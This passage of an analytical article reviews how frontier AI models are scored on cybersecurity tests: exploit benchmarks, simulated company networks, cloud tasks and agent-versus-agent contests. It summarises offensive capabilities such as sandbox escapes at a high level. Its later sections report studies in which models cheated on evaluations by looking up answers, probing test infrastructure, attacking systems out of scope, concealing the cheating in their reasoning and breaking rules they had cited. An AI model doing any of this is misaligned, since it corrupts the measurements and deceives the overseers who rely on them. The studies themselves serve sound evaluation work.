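With coaching, GPT-5.5 gained limited control on 22 flaws instead of 13, but Gemini's number fell from 16 to 8, partly because more of its runs ended in technical failures. Codex raised GPT-5.5's number to 20 and cut the average cost of an attempt from $51 to $10. Neither coaching nor Codex closed the gap between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, so that gap is mostly due to the models themselves.

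### One flaw in May, all 41 in September

By May 2026, one publicly available model out of eight had reached the top level, and on only one flaw. In the main arm, GPT-5.5 could redirect the program but not run its own code. With Codex, it ran its own code once, on the same flaw. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public, ran its own code on 18 of the 41 flaws. Results from the public models alone would have suggested that language models could barely do this.

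Scores then rose very fast. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 78.5% and Claude Opus 5 70%. Anthropic reports that its Mythos 5.1 did substantially better than Opus 5. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested.

These percentages are averages of partial credit over the 41 flaws. In the version that OpenAI reports, a model has five attempts at each flaw, and its score is

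$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{41}\sum_{i=1}^{41} c_i, \qquad c_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if any attempt runs the agent's own code} \\ k_i/16 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $k_i$ is the number of different outcomes the model achieved on flaw $i$ across its attempts. A model that achieved every outcome in the first three levels on every flaw, and nothing above them, would score 9/16, or 56%, without once escaping the sandbox. A score of 100% is less ambiguous. Astra ran its own code at least once on all 41 tasks.

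OpenAI suspected that contamination had inflated the result. The flaws and many accounts of how people had exploited them were public. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different known flaw, and used that one to take control. The grader gave it credit because it checks whether the agent's code ran, not which flaw it exploited. The grader's random values protect well against copying an old exploit word for word, but Lee and Brumley grant that agents draw on remembered techniques, much as human researchers do.

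Earlier checks for contamination had found little. Wang and colleagues compared each model's success on flaws disclosed before and after the end of its training data. The rates were nearly equal for three of the four models. GPT-4.1's fell from 9.7% to 5.6%, but the drop was not statistically significant. Lee and colleagues made the same comparison on SEC-bench with only 15 flaws on each side, so a single task moved the rate by 6.7 points. These checks are no evidence against contamination for Astra, because they covered much weaker models, and a model that solves fewer than one task in eight can't have memorised many solutions.

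So OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. According to the company's announcement, Astra scored 39.0% on it, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%, or 11.5% with looser limits on run length.

The fall in Astra's score from 100% to 39% can't be attributed to memory alone, because several other things changed at the same time. The newer flaws may be harder. OpenAI warns that some of them may not allow code execution at all under the test's conditions, so even a perfect agent might score well below 100%. The agent also has to attack both V8 and official Chrome releases, and the score counts only full success, with no credit for the lower levels.

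The new score also seems to use a different kind of average. Since 39.0% of 20 flaws would be 7.8 flaws, it is probably a success rate over repeated attempts, whereas the original score takes the best of five. If Astra had a 39% chance on every attempt at every flaw, independently, its best-of-five score would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.39)^5 \approx 92\%.$$

If it always succeeded on 39% of the flaws and never on the rest, five attempts would still give a score of 39%. The truth is presumably somewhere in between, and the scoring rule alone could explain anything from none of the gap to most of it.

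GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell by 67 points even with the looser limits, and Astra's fell by 61. For contamination to explain the whole drop, it would have to have inflated both models' scores by more than 60 points. It seems more likely that the scores fell because the test was harder and stricter, with memorization contributing an unknown amount.

Another clue comes from ExploitGym, which Anthropic describes as a follow-on to CyberGym from four academic institutions, with contributions from researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It too uses old, public flaws. OpenAI ran a version with 869 of them: 502 in ordinary programs, 181 in V8 and 186 in the Linux kernel. The agent starts with an input that triggers the flaw and must turn it into an exploit that runs code and retrieves a flag. A judge then confirms that the exploit used the intended flaw, and there is no credit for partial progress.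 Astra scored 42.4% and Sol 30.3%. Astra's scores on these two sets of old flaws differ almost as much as its scores on the old and new versions of ExploitBench, and the age of the flaws can't explain the difference between the two old sets.

OpenAI could narrow the question by scoring the original 41 flaws under the new rules. Until someone does, the 39% is best read on its own. It shows that Astra can exploit flaws it could not have read about in training, at several times Sol's rate. Astra also found and used two zero-days in the process. The 100% is not an estimate of how often Astra would succeed on a newly disclosed flaw.

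### Targets with no known way in

All of these tasks begin with a flaw that somebody has already found. The 226 challenges in Irregular's FrontierCyber instead give the model a security objective on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware, with no planted flaw or planned route. Astra solved 86 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
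| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (7 challenges) | 0% | 0% |

Irregular had to predict the difficulty of the challenges, and its predictions don't look very accurate. Sol did about equally well on Easy, Medium and Hard challenges, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. The total is more trustworthy than the breakdown by difficulty, though some of the failures may again mean only that there was no flaw to find.

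In one success, Astra exploited a zero-day in a widely used open-source database to run code on the server. Astra also ran code through a common browser's JavaScript engine, but the browser's content sandbox was switched off for the test, and Irregular notes that a complete attack would need another flaw to escape the sandbox.

OpenAI's Sandbox Bench has a similar aim. Its 22 challenges use software modelled on parts of the company's internal systems, and all but one of the flaws were zero-days. Astra solved 10 challenges and Sol solved one. Contamination is a minor concern because almost nothing was public for the models to memorise.

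OpenAI's own experts then had Astra attack a widely deployed browser and an operating-system kernel. The experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but they were not allowed to offer ideas or steer the work. Astra had the source code, web access, standard research tools and up to 64 subordinate agents. After 29 hours it had a working attack that escaped the browser's sandbox. The experts then realised that the build they had given it lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the public release, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's rights to full control within 12 hours.

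OpenAI rated Astra "Critical", making it the first model to get that rating, based on four public benchmarks, two internal ones, the experts' tests and Irregular's work. The benchmarks alone could not have determined the rating, because both of its conditions require something new and most of the benchmarks give the model a known flaw. The experts' tests come much closer to those conditions.

Irregular's finding that no attack succeeded against a fully hardened target seems to conflict with those tests. But the two groups tested different products and may not mean the same thing by "hardened", and Irregular's tests ran without public internet access. OpenAI's result still shows that Astra can break at least some well-defended software given enough time and computation. One of OpenAI's two conditions requires "many" systems, and it is more doubtful that one browser and one operating system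 are enough to meet it.

### Counting false alarms

Like capture-the-flag tests, these tests don't penalize an agent for wrong guesses. Claude Opus 4.6 made 7,914 trial runs to solve 29 of the SpiderMonkey tasks in SEC-bench Pro, and it would have received the same score if it had solved them in 29 runs.

In *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026) counted false alarms directly. They asked models whether each of 150 functions (short, self-contained pieces of code) in C, Java and Python was vulnerable. About half were. A model scored a hit only if it also named the exact type of flaw.

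| Model | Flaws found (of 78) | Safe functions flagged (of 72) |
|---|---|---|
| SuperIntel Defense-LLM | 66 | 7 |
| Codex 5.3 | 64 | 11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70 | 20 |
| GPT-5.4 | 58 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72 | 31 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70 | 33 |

The general-purpose models wrongly flagged between 15% and 46% of the safe functions as vulnerable. Sonnet 4.6 found the most flaws, but it did so by flagging more than two thirds of all the functions.

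The model at the top of the table belongs to SuperIntel, the company behind the study. SuperIntel trains models specifically for security work, and Dahiya and colleagues conclude that the field needs such models. Their commercial interest in that conclusion doesn't make the counts wrong, but the counts support it only weakly. SuperIntel's model raised 7 false alarms and Codex 5.3 raised 11, and a difference of four functions out of 72 could easily be due to chance. The comparison is also limited because GPT-5.4 ran without reasoning.

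A balanced set of functions makes every model in the table look better than it would on real software, where most functions are safe. With the same error rates on a program of 1,000 functions, 10 of them vulnerable, Codex 5.3 would find about 8 of the flaws and raise about 150 false alarms. SuperIntel's model would also find about 8, with about 96 false alarms, so an engineer checking either list would spend most of the time on safe functions.

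In the other half of the study, agents attacked five purpose-built web applications, containing 118 known flaws, without seeing the code. The paper's figures are inconsistent here. According to the abstract, general-purpose models given only a simple instruction found 4–8% of the flaws, but the detailed counts for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, add up to 17 of 118, or 14%. With extra security tools, it found 36. When Dahiya and colleagues also gave it a step-by-step testing procedure for each type of flaw, it found 83.

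That is a large improvement from procedure alone, and it weakens the case for specialised models, because Claude is general-purpose. False alarms remained a problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro, following the same kind of procedure, reported 48 real flaws and 45 false ones. Dahiya and colleagues tried to add Mythos and Claude Opus 4.8 to the study, but the provider's safeguards blocked their requests as a cybersecurity risk. The false-alarm rates therefore describe models well behind the current leaders on exploitation benchmarks.

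## Attacks across networks and cloud services

Most of the targets so far were single programs or websites. In a company network, a small flaw on one machine can matter a great deal because of what else that machine can access. For example, the image site's web server might hold a password that also opens the company's payroll database. An agent that gets from the server to the database has used the connection between them, so attacking a whole network requires some understanding of its design, even though a program still scores the result.

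### Scoring an attack by how far it gets

A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines in which an attack takes many steps, each dependent on earlier ones. Experts build AISI's ranges by arranging hosts, services and flaws into a chain that starts once the attacker has access to the network. AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, imitates a small company with about 20 machines in four subnets (separate sections of the network). AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

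To steal data from a protected internal database, the agent has to map the network, break into machines, steal login details and use them to reach other machines. The chain has 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups into nine milestones. An agent gets credit for how far it got, so a run that fails at step 30 scores higher than one that fails at step 3.

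Counting steps works best when there is one intended route. If an agent finds a shortcut, the testers have to decide whether the skipped steps count. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) avoids this problem by counting the machines the agent fully controls, but that could give an agent credit for breaking into machines it didn't need. One of its exercises is a company network whose weaknesses include passwords shared across services, a flaw in the network more than in any one machine.

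Long chains are hard even for an agent that is good at every step. If it succeeds at each step with probability $p$, independently, it completes all 32 with probability $p^{32}$. Then

$$0.963^{32} \approx 0.30, \qquad 0.984^{32} \approx 0.60.$$

Raising the success rate of each step by two percentage points would double the number of completed attacks. Real steps differ in difficulty and an agent can often retry them, so the formula is only a rough guide. Still, it shows why the number of completed attacks can jump suddenly when skill has improved only gradually.

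### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

No model had completed The Last Ones before April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported a few weeks later that GPT-5.5 had completed it in 2 of 10. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes AISI's other range at the time, Cooling Tower, as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Neither model completed it at first. In May, AISI published new results, including some for a newer version of Mythos Preview.

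| Model and date of report | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| GPT-5.5, first report | 2 of 10 | Not completed |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5, May 2026 | 3 of 10 | No completion reported |

Ten attempts are too few to separate these models with any confidence. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good at The Last Ones and had nine successes between them in twenty runs, the newer one would still lead by at least three successes about 18% of the time. The completions of Cooling Tower make it more likely that the improvement is real.

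Average progress is more informative than the number of completed attacks. In April, AISI reported that Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. Three of its ten runs completed all 32, so the other seven must have averaged about 18. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps but never completed the range, so counting only completed attacks would give it the same score as a model that failed at the first machine.

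It is harder to say why a model stops where it does. GLM-5.2, the open-weight model, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI points out that a model may stall because it lacks the skill for that step or because it can't sustain a long plan. Similarly, Mythos Preview's first failures on Cooling Tower are little evidence about its skill with industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network.

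AISI acknowledged that these ranges had no active defenders or defensive tooling, and that models faced no penalty for actions that would set off alerts. An agent could scan every machine without trying to avoid detection. Because of these limits, AISI would not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system, and it promised harder ranges.

### Zero Energy

Models solved Zero Energy, the hardest of the new ranges, the first time it was tested. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security architecture. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the counts and quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry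 de Zoete: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

These results are much firmer than the earlier ones. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were below 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding twelve times in a row. AISI has so far published results on this range only for OpenAI's models, not for Anthropic's or Google's.

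*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a range that imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. Corporate use, management and research each have a separate installation of Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and rights across a company's computers. The range's protections include single sign-on, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and a dedicated workstation for administrators. The agent started with a connection to the network but no account on it. Its task was to gain administrative control of the research computers, which it proved by recovering the stored password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of the main administrator account.

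AISI planted no route to that account. The agents had to form and test hypotheses about the services and build or repair their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. They also had to combine what they learned on different systems. This is closer to reasoning about a design than anything in a capture-the-flag task, where the agent can assume that someone planted a flaw.

Zero Energy only partly addresses AISI's earlier caveat. It ran automated endpoint protection, which is software on each machine that looks for hostile activity. But no security team watched the network, and neither a person nor an AI system responded to the attack, so a warning had no effect on the agent unless the software acted on it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted more than 15 hours, which would have given a competent security team plenty of time to notice.

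AISI lists other differences from a real company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one group of Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation. The software lacked the newest security updates. The network was small, with no real users and no leftover old systems. It was entirely on the company's premises, whereas most organisations now depend on cloud services to manage accounts. The absence of old systems presumably made the range harder than a real network, and most of the other differences made it easier.

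The router also had a misconfiguration that AISI had not intended. The model could use it to make its own connections appear to come from inside the network, and so reach protected services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. This weakens the result as a measure of skill against a hardened network, because the agents could skip an obstacle. The misconfiguration is also fairly good evidence for testing by attack, because the builders and their outside reviewers had examined the design, but the error was in how one device behaved.

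According to Constantin, AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's view that both models meet its Critical threshold. One of OpenAI's two conditions is a novel attack on a hardened target, given only a high-level goal. Zero Energy fits this condition better than the benchmarks with known flaws do, but how strong this evidence is depends on whether a network that nobody is monitoring counts as hardened.

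### Misconfigured clouds

Zero Energy has no cloud services, so it can't test agents on the access-rights problems that the image site might have. Wiz's *Cyber Model Arena* includes 23 tasks that test these. Each is a small cloud system in the style of Amazon's, Microsoft's or Google's, or of Kubernetes, which runs containers across many machines. The agent has to exploit misconfigurations in the system to capture a flag.

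On the image site, the agent might start with the web server's access rights and discover that they also give access to another store, which holds the key to an administrator's account. Each permission might look reasonable to whoever granted it, but the agent has to work out what the permissions allow together, which is what Beyer means by the difference between authorisation and authority. This is probably the closest a flag-scored task comes to a design review.

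At launch, Wiz's benchmark had 257 challenges in five categories and covered 25 pairings of an agent program with a model from the generation of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. *The AI Offensive Security Benchmark* described cloud exploitation at that stage as still "out of reach". Wiz has since regrouped the tasks into four categories with 327 challenges, and the leaderboard has 57 pairings. The best pairing now succeeds in 87% of attempts at the cloud tasks, and the worst in about 35%. The two sets of results aren't strictly comparable because the tasks changed, but that is unlikely to explain so large a rise.

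The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded in each category for six of the current pairings. The number of challenges is in brackets.

| Model and harness | Code flaws (221) | Web interfaces (54) | Web contest tasks (29) | Cloud (23) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon, ADK React | 65.8% | 85.8% | 74.7% | 82.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, Antigravity | 64.9% | 87.0% | 69.0% | 87.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, ADK React | 57.0% | 85.2% | 90.8% | 66.7% |
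| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 55.2% | 84.0% | 81.6% | 63.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 36.3% | 76.5% | 67.8% | 56.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, ADK React | 14.3% | 77.2% | 29.9% | 46.4% |

Skill in one category poorly predicts skill in another. In the same harness, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber beats Gemini 4 Argon by 16 points on the web contest tasks but loses to it by 16 points on cloud tasks. The web score would therefore mislead a reader about which model understands access rights, and the overall score would help only slightly.

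The harness also affects scores, though very unevenly. ADK React is a plain loop with a single command-line tool, while Claude Code is Anthropic's full coding program. Claude Sonnet 5 scores more than twice as high in Claude Code as in ADK React on web contest tasks and on code flaws, 10 points higher on cloud tasks, and no higher on web interfaces. Speed may explain some of the difference, since Wiz stops every run after 1,000 seconds and Sonnet 5 took three times as long per solved task in ADK React. But Gemini 4 Argon scores almost the same overall in ADK React as in Google's own program, Antigravity.

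At launch, Wiz reported that changing the harness could shift a model's score by more than 40 points, and that agent programs did better with models from the same company. Gemini CLI averaged 39.9% with Gemini models and 18.8% with others. The two averages come from different models, so the gap may only reflect stronger Gemini models.

The cloud scores also rest on few tasks. Wiz runs each cloud challenge three times, making 69 attempts per score, so the ten points Sonnet 5 gained there equal about seven attempts. Because Wiz gives the four categories equal weight in the overall score, one cloud task counts about ten times as much as one code task. The cloud tasks come from Wiz's own capture-the-flag challenges, so any published solutions could be in the training data.

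Wiz sells cloud security, so it benefits when readers learn that an AI agent can carry out an attack in minutes for a few dollars. Google, whose models hold the top three places, agreed in 2025 to buy Wiz. Neither fact makes the scores wrong. Wiz does all its scoring with fixed rules rather than an LLM judge, which leaves less room for favouritism in the scoring than in the choice of tasks.

### Branches, employees and alarms

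AISI's early ranges and Wiz's cloud tasks let an agent keep trying with little consequence. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* is meant to give mistakes more serious consequences. Irregular studies real incidents and turns the decisions the attackers faced into an attack tree. This is a diagram in which each branch is a possible route and each node records what has to be true before a step can work. Irregular then builds a new simulated organisation around the tree and keeps it private.

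Some scenarios include simulated employees, who vary in how easily they are fooled, and meeting recordings that contain useful information. Monitoring tools respond to what the agent does. The agent has to track which login works on which machine, which parts of the network trust each other, and how defences on one machine affect what it can do on another. Irregular calls this orchestration and argues that models often manage the individual steps but fail to combine them.

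Across ten long scenarios, Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 59% of attempts on average and GPT-5.6 Sol in 27%. Astra solved nine of the ten at least once, but succeeded in only about 66% of attempts on those nine, if every scenario has equal weight. On Irregular's separate challenges in evading defences, Sol scored 51%, almost level with Astra. Astra's improvement on the long scenarios therefore probably came from better planning and recovery rather than better evasion.

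Irregular also records where runs go wrong, for instance when an agent picks a bad branch or acts on a network state it has imagined. Readers could learn a lot from those records about whether a model understands the system it is attacking, which they can't learn from an average success rate. Irregular calls its measures of long-run errors coarse and admits that no simulation fully reproduces real defenders.

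### Contests against another agent

In attack-and-defence contests, two agents run copies of the same flawed service. Each attacks the other's copy and tries to repair its own while keeping it usable. Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) included such contests in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*. Models scored about 70% on knowledge questions and 20–40% in the contests, but these scores are on different scales, so the size of the gap has no exact meaning. The researchers also found that a good match of harness and model could improve contest results by a factor of up to 2.6.

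A newer contest, CyberArena, comes from researchers at 2077AI and several University of California campuses. 机器之心's *网络安全的AlphaGo时刻，或从这466场Agent对局开始* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, describes 466 matches between 12 pairings of model and harness. Each match has three 20-minute rounds. New flags appear in each round, and repairs carry over to the next. The score is split equally between capturing the opponent's flags, protecting one's own, and keeping the service working, so an agent that switches its service off loses points.

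GPT-5.6 Sol came first with 78.6 points and Claude Opus 5 second with 73.8. The scores are relative, like chess ratings, so they would change with different opponents. GPT-6 Astra does not seem to have been included.

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and the open model GLM-5.3 could each solve the same 30 challenges when nobody was defending. Against opponents who were repairing their services, they captured the flag in only 52%, 37% and 35% of cases, respectively, by the third round. Their perfect scores on undefended targets therefore greatly overstated how well they did against active defenders. Repairs are the obvious cause of the drop, but the contest also added a time limit and the work of defending, which may have contributed.

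In CyberArena, attack and defence ability had a correlation of 0.85 across the 12 pairings, so the good attackers were mostly good defenders too. This is evidence that a flag score also indicates defensive skill, at least for quickly repairing a known kind of service. But except in cryptography, a model that was especially good at attacking one type of flaw was not necessarily good at defending against it.

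One match shows that defence during a live attack rewards a quick repair over a more complete one. GPT-5.6 Sol captured Claude Opus 4.8's flag after 0.7 minutes and repaired its own service after 1.2 minutes. Opus 4.8 independently found the same flaw and two variants of it, but it combined the three fixes into one update and installed it after 18.9 minutes, long after it had lost the flag. Sol scored in all three rounds, and Opus 4.8 never captured a flag. Someone grading a written review of the flaw would probably have given Opus 4.8 the better mark, because it listed more of what was wrong.

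### One way in and the whole list

An agent that completes a range has shown that it can recognise and use a trust relationship, and on Zero Energy nobody had laid out a path for it to follow. Listing the other weak relationships is a separate skill, and simple arithmetic shows how much an agent's performance on the two can differ.

Suppose a network has five independent weaknesses, each enough to reach the flag, and an agent has a 40% chance of noticing each one. Its chance of getting in is

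$$1 - (1 - 0.4)^5 \approx 92\%.$$

The model's expected recall as a reviewer is 40%, and its chance of listing all five weaknesses is $0.4^5$, or about 1%. The gap between its success as an attacker and as a reviewer widens as a network has more weaknesses, because each one helps the attacker and gives the reviewer one more thing to miss. A range score therefore overstates a model's understanding most when the system is badly secured.

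Running the agent again helps only if it takes a different route. Twelve successful runs might reveal twelve weaknesses or the same one twelve times, and the success count would be the same. Testers could make the agent look for new routes by closing each one after the agent uses it and starting again until it fails. This would produce a rough list of weaknesses in the order the agent found them, but an owner with only a week for repairs needs them ranked by importance.

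The importance of a weakness depends on the whole network. If four of the five routes pass through one overly powerful account, the owner should restrict that account first, even if the agent got in by the fifth. To work out that priority, a model has to compare routes it did not take, and none of these tests requires it to do so.

Repair is a partial exception, because CyberArena checks that a service still works after an agent has changed it. But patching one program is fairly contained. Narrowing the access rights of the image site's server could break the temporary links, the nightly backup or another service its owner has forgotten about. Proposing that change would require knowing who relies on those rights and for what. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes an exercise closer to this work, in which models looked for misconfigurations in the institute's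 own cloud platform.

Some weaknesses give an attacker no way in. If the image site keeps no record of who deleted which picture, an agent could capture every flag on the system without having any reason to mention the missing log. The owner would find out about it only after a break-in, when trying to work out what the intruder had done.

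## Why a captured flag can mislead

A flag score is valid only if an agent that returned the flag broke in to get it and an agent that returned nothing couldn't have broken in. Both conditions fail often enough to change results. Many contest tasks have published solutions, which an agent with internet access can look up. An agent can also return nothing because it ran out of tokens halfway through a sound attack or refused to start.

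### How often agents try to cheat

In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported how often five models tried to cheat in its security tests. AISI defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal that is out of scope or against the rules. Common examples were searching the internet for the solution, attacking systems other than the target, and probing the test software for a leaked answer. Nobody had prompted the models to do this. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates.

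| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

With 475 runs per model, the gap between GPT-5.4 (67 runs) and Mythos Preview (37) is probably too large to be chance, but the order of the three OpenAI models means little. AISI found no clear link between capability and cheating, and thinks the details of a model's training matter more. An LLM monitor counted the cases and may have missed some, so the rates are lower bounds.

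These rates also count attempts to cheat, many of which may have failed. AISI's staff read the records behind its published capability scores by hand, and to the best of their knowledge, no cheating has inflated those scores. GPT-5.4's rate of 14.1% therefore doesn't mean that its score was 14% too high.

Asking a model afterwards is a poor way to find out whether it cheated. The models did not consistently report an attempt, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was not much better as evidence. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, because the model controls when it reasons in writing. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the cheating in 40% of cases.

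The most extreme attempt came in a task that had no honest solution because AISI had misconfigured it. The model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own test infrastructure, and set off a security alert. An unsolvable task is a bad measure of skill, and this one also shows how a fault in a task can encourage cheating.

### Passes that contain a shortcut

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) measured how much cheating can affect a score. The researchers, from the security firm Dreadnode, ran 22 models on 23 medium-difficulty Cybench tasks. Each agent had a command line, web search tools, and up to 30 minutes or 1,000 steps. The models did every task three times: once with no rule against cheating, once with an instruction to solve it legitimately, and once with a list of forbidden actions and a warning that any of them meant automatic failure.

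An LLM judge and a pattern-matching program each checked all 1,518 runs. The judge reconsidered the cases where the two disagreed, and a person settled the remaining disagreements. Kouremetis and colleagues then excluded 23 runs in which Grok 4.20 had barely acted, leaving 1,495.

| | No rule | Instruction | List and warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with an attempt to cheat | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |
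| Tasks passed | 41.5% | 42.2% | 36.6% |
| Tasks passed without cheating | 26.1% | 36.0% | 34.4% |
| Share of passes that involved cheating | 37.1% | 14.7% | 5.9% |

Without a rule against cheating, 21 of the 22 models attempted it, and 78 of the 210 passes involved it. Kouremetis and colleagues attribute the whole difference between the 41.5% and 26.1% pass rates to cheating. They describe some scores as inflated up to fivefold, as with GPT-5.4, which passed 10 tasks but only 2 without cheating.

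A gap of 15 points overstates how far the scores exceeded the models' real ability. When told not to cheat, GPT-5.4 solved 9 tasks cleanly. Claude Opus 4.8 went from 8 clean solutions to 20, one more than its earlier total including cheated solutions. These models had evidently looked up answers to many tasks they could solve themselves. If 36.0% is a fair estimate of the models' ability without cheating, the raw average was about 5 or 6 points too high.

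The estimate is rough because each model tried each task only once per instruction. Kouremetis and colleagues calculate that a difference of four tasks or fewer for one model could be due to chance. The changes for GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.8 are well above that threshold.

The criterion for counting a pass as cheated was also broad. A run was marked as cheating if a search included the contest's name, whether or not the search led to a solution. In the first condition, nobody had told the agents that they couldn't search, so some of those searches might not be cheating by AISI's definition, though they still spoil the measurement.

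Stricter instructions reduced the number of runs with web cheating from 161 to 25, but runs that probed the test environment rose from 15 to 29 under the plain instruction and still numbered 20 under the strictest. After the warning, eight models still had at least one cheated pass, and in seven runs the model mentioned the rule in its reasoning and then broke it.

### Why earlier audits found so much less

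Two earlier audits of Cybench had made cheating look rare. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, searched its old test records in 2025. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, reports that 0.3% of CAISI's Cybench logs contained a solution obtained by cheating. In April 2026, *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, by Stein, Brown and colleagues, reported cheating in 3.4% of successful runs. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of logs and the second counts only successful runs.

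| Source | Runs counted | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Solved by cheating | All runs | 0.3% |
| Stein and colleagues | Successful, with cheating | Successful runs | 3.4% |
| Kouremetis and colleagues, no rule | Successful, with cheating | Successful runs | 37.1% |
| Kouremetis and colleagues, no rule | Successful, with cheating | All runs | 15.4% |
| Kouremetis and colleagues, no rule | Any attempt | All runs | 33.0% |
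| AISI | Any attempt | All runs | 7.8–14.1% |

Dividing by all runs, rather than only successful ones, makes cheating look rarer, because a failed run can't contain a successful cheat. If a quarter of CAISI's runs had succeeded, the cases that made up 0.3% of its logs would have made up 1.2% of its successes. The two early audits differ less in their counts than in their percentages. CAISI found 4 cases, and Stein and colleagues found 16.

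The denominators explain little of the gap between those audits and Dreadnode's. On CAISI's basis, Dreadnode's figure is 15.4%, still about fifty times higher. Some of that difference arises because CAISI counted only cases where cheating produced the solution and a person confirmed it. CAISI notes that failed attempts were much more common. For instance, every model it tested tried to guess a flag at least once, and no guess worked.

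The models and tools differed too. CAISI's records came mostly from older models, and only o3 and GPT-5 had successfully looked up solutions. Those agents had to reach the internet through their coding tools, while Dreadnode gave its agents a search tool. Stein and colleagues audited existing runs, so they could not control what the agents could access.

Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that other testers' instructions may already have suppressed some cheating. That can't explain CAISI's low rate, because its earlier Cybench prompts did not forbid looking up flags or walkthroughs either, according to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*.

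AISI's tasks had rules, so its rates are best compared with Dreadnode's rates of attempts in runs that also had rules. The three models in both studies, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, averaged 12% in AISI's runs. In Dreadnode's runs, they averaged 20% with the plain instruction and 6% with the warning. The tasks were different, but the two studies don't seem to conflict.

### Three time horizons for one model

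Testers who catch a model cheating still have to decide how to score it. METR (2026), a research group that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, faced the same problem when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks rather than security ones. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard harness. In one case, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer.

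METR estimates a time horizon as AISI does, but for a 50% success rate instead of 80%.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

Counting the attempts as failures may give too low a figure, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly, as Opus 4.8 did on Cybench. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of the suite's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or longer.

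METR considers none of the three figures robust. It concluded that Sol was not far ahead of existing models, based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend. That conclusion is reasonable, but the time-horizon test contributed very little to it.

### Attempts that end too early

Errors in the other direction are easier to overlook because a failed run looks the same whatever caused it. *BSides 2026* (Underhill, 2026) describes a study by Tarun Koyalwar in which agents attacked 54 web applications without seeing the code. In many failed runs, the model had named the right flaw, or even its catalogue number, and then sent a malformed request or kept attacking the wrong machine. Those are real failures of execution that would also hinder an attacker. But a model that was making steady progress when the testers stopped it also scores zero.

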